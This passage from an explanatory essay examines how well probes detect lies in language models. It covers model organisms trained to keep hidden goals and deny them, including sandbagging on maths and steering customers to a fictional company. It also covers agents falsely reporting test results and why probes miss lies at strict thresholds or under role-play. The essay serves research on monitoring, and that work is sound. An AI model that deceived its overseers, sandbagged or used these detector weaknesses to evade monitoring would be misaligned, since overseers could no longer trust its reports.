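Researchers also dispute the claim that networks are clean. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata himself calls the claim a working hypothesis. inneratom-ai tested 23 models to see how many neurons each needs on a given token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Within a family, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share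 of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, so researchers would have more to check on every token even if each neuron were easy to describe.

### From a selective neuron to a selective probe

A probe adds up thousands of activations, so it can be unselective even if every neuron is perfectly selective. Suppose one neuron is active only when the model is misleading someone, and another only when it is writing fiction. In the training data, every deceptive transcript is fiction and no honest one is, so both neurons have the value 1 in all the deceptive transcripts and 0 in all the honest ones. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives the two neurons equal weight. If there are equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, it also puts the 50% threshold halfway between the two groups.

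A lie told at work activates one of the two neurons, which puts the probe's score exactly at the threshold. An honest short story activates the other neuron and gets the same score. If the company raises the threshold slightly to reduce false alarms, the probe misses every lie outside fiction, even though the first neuron detects them perfectly.

A probe can also combine neurons that each carry little information into a much more selective signal, as brain decoders do with brain areas. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared single neurons with trained classifiers as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than the classifiers. Readable neurons may be more useful for checking a probe than for replacing it. If a developer can see that half of a probe's weight is on a neuron that responds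 to fiction, they know to add honest fiction to the training data.

Brains have selective neurons as well. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a 2005 study by Quiroga and others of neurons that respond to a particular person across different pictures. An fMRI scanner can't isolate these cells, but a developer can read any neuron in a model. The developer can also compare the model with randomised copies, and generate thousands of honest stories to count a probe's false alarms. Selectivity is therefore much easier to measure in models than in brains.

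Neuroscientists can pool many studies to estimate a region's selectivity, as Poldrack did for Broca's area, because the region is in roughly the same place in most people. But a probe's weights are specific to one model, so developers have to measure selectivity again for each model. Results can also vary between models. Another of Al Zami's role-play detectors carried over between kinds of lie better than ordinary probes did on three models, but worse on a fourth.

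Deception probes are easier to measure than brain regions, but they are not yet reliably selective. Among replies that deny knowledge, an alarm from Al Zami's wording-sensitive detector has a Bayes factor of at most 1.05 as a sign of deception, compared with 2.3 for activity in Broca's area as a sign of language. But a developer who finds that a detector isn't selective can build another with different training data, while a neuroscientist can't make Broca's area more selective.

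## Whether there is a known state to test a probe against

To measure how selective a probe is, researchers need transcripts correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. Suppose the company's coding agent reports that all tests passed when two failed. The report is a lie if the agent saw the failures, but a mistake if it overlooked them. The words are the same either way, so whoever labels the transcript has to know what the agent believed.

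Wrong labels can make an accurate probe score lower than an inaccurate one. Suppose researchers label 100 role-playing transcripts as lies, but in 50 of them the model had sincerely taken on its character's beliefs. A perfect lie detector flags only the other 50, so its true positive rate is 50% and its balanced accuracy is 0.75. A probe that merely detects role-play flags all 100 and, if none of the honest transcripts contain role-play, has a balanced accuracy of 1.

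### Mistakes, habits and roles

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. It defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper adapts a ranking of deception from research on animals. The stick insect's camouflage is at the bottom, and conditioned behaviour is one level up. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden once it is outside. It may be misleading its owner on purpose, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like this dog than like a poker player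 who bluffs because of what an opponent will think.

Role-play is harder to classify. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been an incident, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but it also described itself snapping to attention with a ramrod-straight posture. It seemed to be writing fiction, and writing false sentences in fiction isn't lying. When the researchers asked Gemini who would likely write prompts like these, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

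Smith, Chughtai and Nanda tested whether a prompt can change a model's beliefs by telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. They had great difficulty getting Gemini to drop the claim, whereas in scenarios like the secret-agent one, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its claim to be Qwen an honest mistake.

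People infer an animal's beliefs from its actions and its desires. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it presumably believes there is food there. Researchers are unsure of a language model's desires as well as its beliefs. A chatbot also only talks, so they can't compare its words with its actions, and questioning it is unreliable if it is keeping up a lie. Agents offer better evidence, because an agent that denies having opened a file may have left a record of opening it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are therefore more hopeful about studying agents, and they don't consider the problem insoluble.

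### Lying on instruction

Neuroscientists who study lying face part of the same problem. In *Sex, Lies and fMRI*, participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves and about general knowledge. The next day they answered 120 questions in a scanner, under instructions to lie on half. The experimenters therefore knew the true answers and when each person was supposed to lie, but they couldn't check whether anyone was deceiving. *Deceptively simple* reports the objection that people who lie because an experimenter tells them to are only following instructions. Experimenters can let people choose when to lie, but then they get fewer lies and have less control. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* therefore records which experiments used instructed lies.

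*Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* describes an attempt to separate deceiving from giving the opposite answer. Participants picked three pictures out of ten, then said in the scanner whether each picture shown was one of theirs. In one condition they answered truthfully, and in another they always gave the opposite answer. In the third they had to fool other people by mixing true and false answers in a pattern of their own. Any difference between the last two conditions can't come just from saying the opposite of the truth, but it could come from inventing and tracking a pattern, which takes memory and planning. Trained people can also blur the contrast between truth and lies by doing mental arithmetic during the control questions, according to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*.

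These experimenters had one advantage over AI researchers. Someone who writes down their date of birth on Monday still believes it in the scanner on Tuesday, whereas a model's answer to a neutral question is a weaker guide to what it believes under a different prompt. But AI researchers can read a model's written reasoning and choose which secret to give it.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used the questionnaire method on a large scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked models questions neutrally, asked again under pressure and looked for contradictions, which gave them about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. When GPT-5 re-checked the candidate lies with all the relevant information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many apparent cases of flattery turned out to be answers that varied at random. The researchers say they still find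 it hard to trust even their best labels.

They also trained models to recognise their own lies. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Wrong labels could explain the drop. A model playing a company spokesperson may believe the company's story while in the role, in which case a detector trained on such "lies" learns to detect a change of role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that truth, deception and lie probes often fail when a model takes on a persona whose beliefs contradict the facts.

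### Thirteen models with a secret

In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test designed around this problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) first surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Several teams had checked only that their models behaved as intended. One team had said that its models, trained to deliberately underperform on tests (known as sandbagging), "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

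Asking such models about their beliefs doesn't help much. Many of these models started from Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which has no planted goal, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training, and four of its answers were false confessions.

They therefore trained their own organisms from two newer Qwen models that write out their reasoning. For each secret, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's answers under that prompt, and had another model edit the answers for consistency. They then deleted the prompt and trained the model on the edited answers, so that it would behave the same way without being told to. Seven secrets and two models would have given 14 organisms, but one didn't lie consistently enough to use.

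One model organism is meant to believe its user is a woman. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine form, *allée*. When someone asks whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, then answers that it has no information. The reasoning in these two cases is much better evidence of a lie than the false answer alone.

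However, the researchers had trained the model on this reasoning too, so it might only be repeating that training. To check, they used new tasks in which the secret was relevant but nobody asked about it. The two gender organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the secret in 78% of cases on average, and those built on the older one in 60%. An earlier organism by another team, which should have assumed its users were female, assumed they were male 23% of the time. The organisms trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

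Cooney and colleagues compared these trained liars with 31 models that they had told to lie about facts the models knew. On the models told to lie, all four of their detectors tended to work better the more capable the model was. But the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning had much lower median scores on the trained liars.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
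|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked the lies fairly well, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the researchers had set its alarm threshold using ordinary requests, and that threshold was wrong for these lies. A company that has never seen its agent's lies would have the same difficulty choosing a threshold.

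The fourth detector, a language model that reads the whole transcript including the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. That figure makes the detector look better than it is, because the researchers had kept only lies in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

Cooney and colleagues also gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret in its prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than guessing, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that training caused its decline. The scores fit two explanations, that training changed the signal the probe detects or that the trained model doesn't treat its denial as a lie in the same way.

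### A weak hope and a strong one

How good a lie detector has to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they will be one useful auditing tool among several, which they can be even if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a certain goal. Anyone who argues for letting an agent work unsupervised because its probe has flagged nothing needs something like the strong hope to be true.

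For a quiet reading to lower the probability of a lie from 50% to 5%, the probe can miss only about one lie in twenty. The researchers set the Did-You-Lie probe to raise an alarm on 1% of ordinary answers. If it has the same false positive rate on the trained models' honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 means that it catches 31% of lies. An alarm then has a Bayes factor of 31, which is more than enough for the weak hope, but a quiet reading has a factor of 0.70 and lowers the probability of a lie only from 50% to 41%.

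The same paper shows how easily a detection rate can be wrong. Researchers at Apollo Research had reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. To set a false positive rate of 1%, a researcher should average the probe's scores over each harmless answer, then choose the threshold that only 1% of those averages exceed. Apollo's released code instead set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens from all the answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low, so the probe had been raising false alarms on more than 1% of harmless answers.

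| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Bayes factor of an alarm | Bayes factor of a quiet reading |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96 | 0.04 |
| 73.2% | 73 | 0.27 |

The correction hardly matters to someone who investigates alarms, but when the probe raises no alarm, the odds of deception are almost seven times what the original figure implied. Even the corrected figure comes from role-play, where it is unclear whether the model is lying.

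### Testing for statements the model believes are false

Four months later, FAR.AI published much better results. Its paper, *Telling FIBS*, avoids the question of intent by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false when it makes them. If the coding agent believes that two tests failed but reports that they passed, that is a knowing falsehood, even if the tests did pass. A misleading statement that the model believes is true doesn't count.

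The paper accepts three kinds of evidence about belief:

- **The transcript.** A tool has just reported two failed tests, and the agent says that there were none.
- **A neutral question.** The model gives one answer when nothing is at stake and another under pressure.
- **Training.** The model could have done well in training only by learning the fact in question.

FAR.AI calls a falsehood "contextual" if a reader can detect it from the transcript alone, and "introspective" if the reader would also need to know something about the model. A false denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because the same sentence may be true of one model and false of another.

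The team trained its probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods, because anyone can check those labels and use the same transcripts for different models. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the team added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The dataset includes every combination of honest and dishonest answers to the first question and the follow-up, so "yes" is sometimes a lie and sometimes the truth. The team estimates that 0.74% of its labels are wrong. Hopkins and colleagues had far more trouble with their labels, but they were labeling harder cases.

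FAR.AI's probes are larger as well. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes each read one layer, while FAR.AI's largest, the axial probe, reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. It is a small neural network that combines information across tokens, then across layers. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, it has 7.6 million weights, compared with about 31,000 for a set of six linear probes.

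To score an answer, the researchers usually append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the reply themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two replies. Subtracting cancels anything about the conversation that raises both outputs equally, such as a suspicious topic. With such follow-up questions, the probes also did well at spotting agents secretly working on a forbidden task.

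The team then tested the probes on eight organisms with hidden goals. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues. FAR.AI trained the eighth to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, whenever a business customer asks about renting processors, and to deny that it has this goal. For each organism, the probe had to distinguish the organism's denials of its real goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the organisms, with the highest on Bird Labs. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms in mathematics.

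The most striking test used two nearly identical AI models that both denied having a certain goal, though only one of them had it. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so a person or a language model reading the text could only guess which denial was the lie. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Neuroscientists cannot scan two people who are nearly identical except for one secret and have them say the same sentence.

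The two denials come from different networks, so the probe might be responding to some other effect of their training. Comparing lies and honest denials within a single organism rules that out, but those lies and denials answer different questions. The probe does well in both tests, so neither weakness alone is likely to explain its results. As another check, Al Zami and colleagues run a fine-tuned model's transcripts through the original model. If a detector separates the lies only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it is responding to that model's state and not to the text. When they tested their own detector on organisms with a gender secret, it narrowly beat random directions on a Llama model and failed to beat them on a Mistral model.

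Another result makes it less clear what the probe detects. The Bird Labs model promotes the company only when its prompt identifies the customer as a business. When the prompt says the customer is on the free plan, the model behaves like the original, and the probe flags only 2% of its denials. FAR.AI suggests that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal in that setting. The probe may instead detect only whether the goal is currently active. Either way, if the company tested such a model under the free plan, it would learn almost nothing from the low readings about how the model treats businesses.

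### Why the two papers disagree

*Telling FIBS* includes a direct comparison on the seven shared organisms. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing lies about the model's own secret from honest answers. The last column is for simple linear probes that FAR.AI trained on its own dataset, each reading one of the four deeper layers.

| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe | Single-layer linear probes |
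|---|---|---|---|
| Four with other secrets, such as inventing citations | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Two with gender secrets | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81–0.92 |
| One that underperforms in mathematics | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.86 |

Probe design explains a large part of the gap. With the same training data, the axial probe's median is about 0.09 higher than that of a single-layer linear probe reading the best layer, and about 0.21 higher than that of one reading the worst.

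**Training data** probably matters too, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Cooney and colleagues trained the Did-You-Lie probe on a narrow range of lies, using answers about which country a city is in. FAR.AI trained its linear probes on far more varied data, yet at the worst layer they did no better than the Did-You-Lie probe. At the best layer they scored 0.11 higher, but FAR.AI identified that layer from the test results. That lead also reflects every other difference between the studies, such as their questions.

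**The follow-up question** also differed. The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations while the organism answers a question about whether it lied. FAR.AI appended no question in this comparison and read the denial itself. It also left in the model's reasoning, which mentions the secret, so the probe may have detected traces of it. When FAR.AI removed the reasoning and added its usual follow-up, the axial probe averaged about 0.82 on the gender organisms, no better than the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.83. On the four organisms in the first row, it stayed at about 0.92.

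**The way researchers planted the goals** can't explain the gap in the table, because the organisms were the same (though Cooney and colleagues' figures also include versions built on the older Qwen model). But it may help explain the headline figure of 0.997. The institute trained its organisms on edited transcripts, while FAR.AI trained Bird Labs to reproduce the word-by-word probabilities of a copy that had the goal written in its prompt. Bird Labs is easy to expose even without a probe. When the researchers asked it whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie, they got an AUROC of 0.99. Across all eight organisms, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

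Some of the disagreement also comes from using different measures. The institute's headline figures are balanced accuracies at a strict threshold, while FAR.AI's are mostly AUROCs. With the reasoning removed and a false positive rate of 2%, the axial probe detects a median of 37% of the lies told by the seven shared organisms. That is a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65, even though FAR.AI had the advantage of setting each threshold on the organism's own honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues also found weak performance at strict thresholds: at a false positive rate of 1%, none of the six detectors they tested this way detected half of the lies on any of their four models.

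### Lies that researchers can verify

FAR.AI found that larger probes with broader training data rank lies instilled by training much better than the probes the institute tested, which could barely detect them. The strong hope is still out of reach, because at a 2% false positive rate the value of a quiet reading varies enormously from one secret to another.

| Organism | Lies caught | Bayes factor of a quiet reading | Probability of a lie, starting from 10% |
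|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 94% | 0.06 | 0.7% |
| Median of the seven shared organisms | 37% | 0.64 | 6.7% |
| Underperforms in mathematics | 5% | 0.97 | 9.7% |

A company that doesn't know what secret its agent might have can't tell which row applies.

Better probes alone can't solve the problem that Cooney and colleagues call circularity. To prove that an organism is lying, its makers have to establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method has exposed. Both teams counted a denial of a hidden goal as a lie only when the written reasoning revealed the goal. FAR.AI then hid the reasoning from the probe in its main tests, but those tests still lacked the lies that the selection had left out.

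The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose 60% of a model's lies leave a trace in its reasoning, and a probe catches 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Researchers who test the probe only on the first kind will report a detection rate of 90%, when the true rate is 66%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, they will think a quiet reading has a Bayes factor of 0.10 when it is 0.34.

A disputed label can be hard to settle, as with the model organism that underperforms in mathematics. The model states in its reasoning that it was trained to underperform, yet the probe flags almost none of its denials as lies. FAR.AI argues that the probe may be right, because the model may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks. A second tool, which translates activations into answers to questions, also flagged only 6% of these denials. When the researchers put an example of the model's underperformance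 earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The second tool also reads activations, so both could miss the same thing. Adding the example puts evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods the probe was trained on. If researchers trust the labels when a probe succeeds and doubt them when it fails, no result can count against the probe.

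One of FAR.AI's tests uses falsehoods that nobody planted for the experiment. Models from Chinese developers sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions and sometimes true ones. On all but the smallest of six models, the probes separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But a language model labelled the answers by whether they were false, which isn't the same as whether the model that gave them believed them. The researchers also left out the 81% to 92% of answers that were neither clearly false nor fully truthful. For some models, the truthful answers came from very few questions, so the probe could have been responding partly to the topic.

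Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which one team trains model organisms to evade a detector while another team improves it. The contests would show whether the detector still works against deliberate attempts to fool it, but the first team would still have to prove that its model organisms were lying.

The company with the coding agent can reliably label one kind of lie, a false report about the agent's own work. It can plant a failing test, confirm from the logs that the agent received the result, and see what the agent reports. If it does this hundreds of times, it can measure how often its probe misses such lies. The company has no comparable way to label the agent's answer when someone asks the agent whether it has a hidden goal.

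## Whether the model acts on what the probe reads

A probe that detects an agent's false reports of test results may be reading information the agent uses to decide what to write, or information that is merely present at the same time. Decoding the information doesn't show that the agent uses it, because the agent uses it only if changing it would change what the agent does.

A signal that is only a by-product of lying can still be a good warning sign, but it may be absent when the agent lies. If the agent's false reports depend on the signal, a low reading is much better evidence that a report is honest.

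### Decodable categories in the brain

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for this difference in human vision. They used two sets of brain scans, each from 15 people looking at pictures. They trained a classifier on the activity around each point in the brain to sort the pictures, for example into animate and inanimate. They also timed other people sorting the same pictures by pressing a key. Pictures farther from the classifier's boundary are clearer cases. If the brain sorts pictures using the same information, people should find those pictures easier and sort them faster.

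| Distinction | Points where a classifier could tell the categories apart | Points where distance from the boundary predicted people's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set of scans | 11,745 | 6,410 |
| Animate or inanimate, second set of scans | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

The animate-or-inanimate counts in the last column come entirely from the animate pictures. The count for inanimate pictures was zero in both sets of scans, although people can tell that a chair isn't alive. So a missing correlation doesn't prove that the brain ignores a signal. Even where there is a correlation, the brain may not be using the signal. Grootswagers and his co-authors say that the correlation they found does not imply a causal link, and *Decoding the Brain* rates this kind of evidence as relatively weak.

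### Early tests on language models

Researchers can control what information a network needs for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present in one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses (guessing gives 50%). Much of this information came from the word embeddings the network started with. With random starting embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%.

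In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the trained model BERT and checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. They trained a probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until probes did no better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

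| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, nothing removed | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe found the starts of phrases fairly well, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT had already used it in earlier layers. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but this required deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions as a control lowered it almost as much. Only about 5 of the 87 points can be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

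### Three ways to intervene

**Removing a direction** means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it: h − (h·u)u, where h is the list of activations and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. With u = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (2, 1) have a score of 2. Subtracting 2u leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0.

**Swapping activations** uses two runs that differ in one respect, such as whether the coding agent's log contains two failed tests or none. A researcher copies the activations at one layer from the run with failures into the run without them. If the agent then reports failures that aren't in its log, its report depends on something in those activations.

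**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs. Researchers subtracted one instead to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

A company that takes a low probe reading as evidence that a behaviour is absent needs to know whether the behaviour can happen without the signal. Removing the signal tests this. Steering tests only whether the signal is enough to produce the behaviour, and it could work equally well whether or not the behaviour depends on the signal. Suppose an agent falsely reports success on 40% of planted failures. If removing the probe's direction cuts this to 2%, nearly all the false reports depend on that direction. If the rate falls only to 25%, more than half of them can happen without it, and the probe may read low when they do.

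### From a direction to a predicted change

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made a prediction from a reading of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states, then tested that prediction.

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed components that vary in neutral text. The result was one direction per emotion.
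2. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The model chose between them in 4,032 paired questions, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess.
3. They measured each direction while the model read about each activity. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74.
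4. If the model uses these signals, adding "blissful" while it reads about an activity should make it choose that activity more often, and adding "hostile" should make it choose it less often.
5. They steered half of the activities and left the others alone. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303.

On the usual Elo scale, if an activity's rating rises by 212 points, the model would pick it 77% of the time over one it used to rate equally. If the rating falls by 303 points, the model would pick it 15% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the correlation in the third step strongly predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85).

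This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the signals. But the answers are stated preferences, and nobody observed the model choosing its work. The steering may also have changed how the model interpreted the activity, since doing something blissfully is different from simply doing it. The researchers also investigated this possibility.

### A good probe can be a poor lever

When steering along a probe's weights does nothing, the model may still use the state, because the weights may be the wrong direction to steer in. Imagine an activation A that rises by 1 when the model lies but also varies with the topic, and an activation B that varies only with the topic, by the same amount. Subtracting B from A gives a perfect lie detector, with weights of 1 and −1. B gets a weight only because it cancels out the topic, but steering along the probe's weights lowers B anyway, as a change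 of topic might. Brain decoders give weight to motor areas for the same reason in experiments where people look at pictures and press buttons.

The alternative is to steer along the difference between the average activations for lies and honest answers, here (1, 0). Under standard assumptions, the best linear probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is that difference and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between Δμ and Σ⁻¹Δμ on three models, using truthfulness and sentiment. They chose steering strengths so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was either Δμ itself or closer to Δμ than the best probing direction was.

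Restricting a probe to directions with a large effect on later layers often lowers its accuracy only slightly. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes restricted this way had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, and steering with them worked better by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Steering along a direction and erasing it can also give different results. In a medical case, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering did not correct failures that a probe could detect, although erasing the direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points.

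Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that a truth probe reads with those that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would have produced fewer than one. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features on the probe list only and 1% for random features. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

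### What a removal can hide

When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, caused another to have a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers, but it was partial, noisy and uneven. Removing a component can therefore make it look less important than it is.

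Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along. In four models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They multiplied those neurons' signal by a factor λ, where 1 leaves the model untouched, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. A later part's contribution was close to a linear function of λ, own + γλ, where "own" is what the part contributes without the signal. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and in 52, which they call counterweights, the slope was negative.

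A counterweight can make an experiment underestimate a neuron's effect. For example, if a neuron adds 5 points to the verdict "true" and a counterweight has γ = −2 and no contribution of its own, the total is 3. Removing the neuron's signal also removes the counterweight's −2, so the total falls to 0. The experimenter measures a drop of 3 instead of 5, although nothing has switched on to replace the neuron. If this account holds more widely, researchers could measure the counterweights and correct for them.

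Redundancy is harder to correct for. In animals, two brain areas can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on such experiments, destroying either area impairs these movements only briefly, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment. Someone who tested the areas one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches whose song recovered after permanent damage to a brain region called NIf, so the effect of losing a region can depend on when it is measured. It can also depend on the bird's age. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* notes that losing NIf disrupts an adult's song for hours to days, whereas inactivating it in a young bird returns the song to an earlier, babbling stage. Removing a direction from a model is more like suddenly silencing NIf than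 permanently damaging it. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can't recover over time as the finches did, and the intervention may disrupt later layers by giving them activations they never normally receive.

### The same effect, several roles

Even a clean effect does not show what role the signal plays, which Hu and colleagues treat as a separate question from whether the model uses it. Adding a "deception" direction might make a model say more false things by strengthening an intention to mislead, by making the model treat the conversation as fiction, or by impairing its recall of facts.

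Tiwari's experiment removed features of a truth probe from a model that had been told to lie. The model's accuracy did not improve, although the removal might be expected to make it more honest. Across 800 statements, its answer changed from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. The features had been pushing the model towards answering "True", whether or not that was correct.

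Hu and colleagues recommend stating a direction's supposed role in advance and working out what else should change and what should stay the same. If a direction carries an intention to mislead, strengthening it should produce falsehoods that serve some purpose in the conversation, and the model should still recall the facts when another part of its task requires them. Neither prediction would hold if strengthening the direction damaged the model's recall instead.

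### What a model reports about itself and what it does

Steering a model along a direction can change a behaviour other than the intended one. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, applying each direction at the same strength in two settings. In one, the model answered a questionnaire on personality and another on willingness to take risks. In the other, it played two gambling games, one where it turned over cards that might carry a loss and one where it pumped up a balloon that might burst.

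The researchers used nine methods, from four families, to build their directions. They counted a direction's effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. The table gives median effects in the same units.

| What the direction came from | Effect on the games | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
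| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of 40 game tests. A model steered to describe itself as a thrill-seeker did not play like one. Directions derived from the model's own choices passed all 16 game tests, but they kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other game, so they seem to encode a policy for one game more than a taste for risk.

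The instructions appeared to affect both reports and choices. But they contain phrases such as "as many cards as possible", and only 32% of the effect on the games remained after the researchers removed directions for quantity words and other shortcuts. They found no general risk-taking direction that reliably controlled both reports and choices, whichever method they used.

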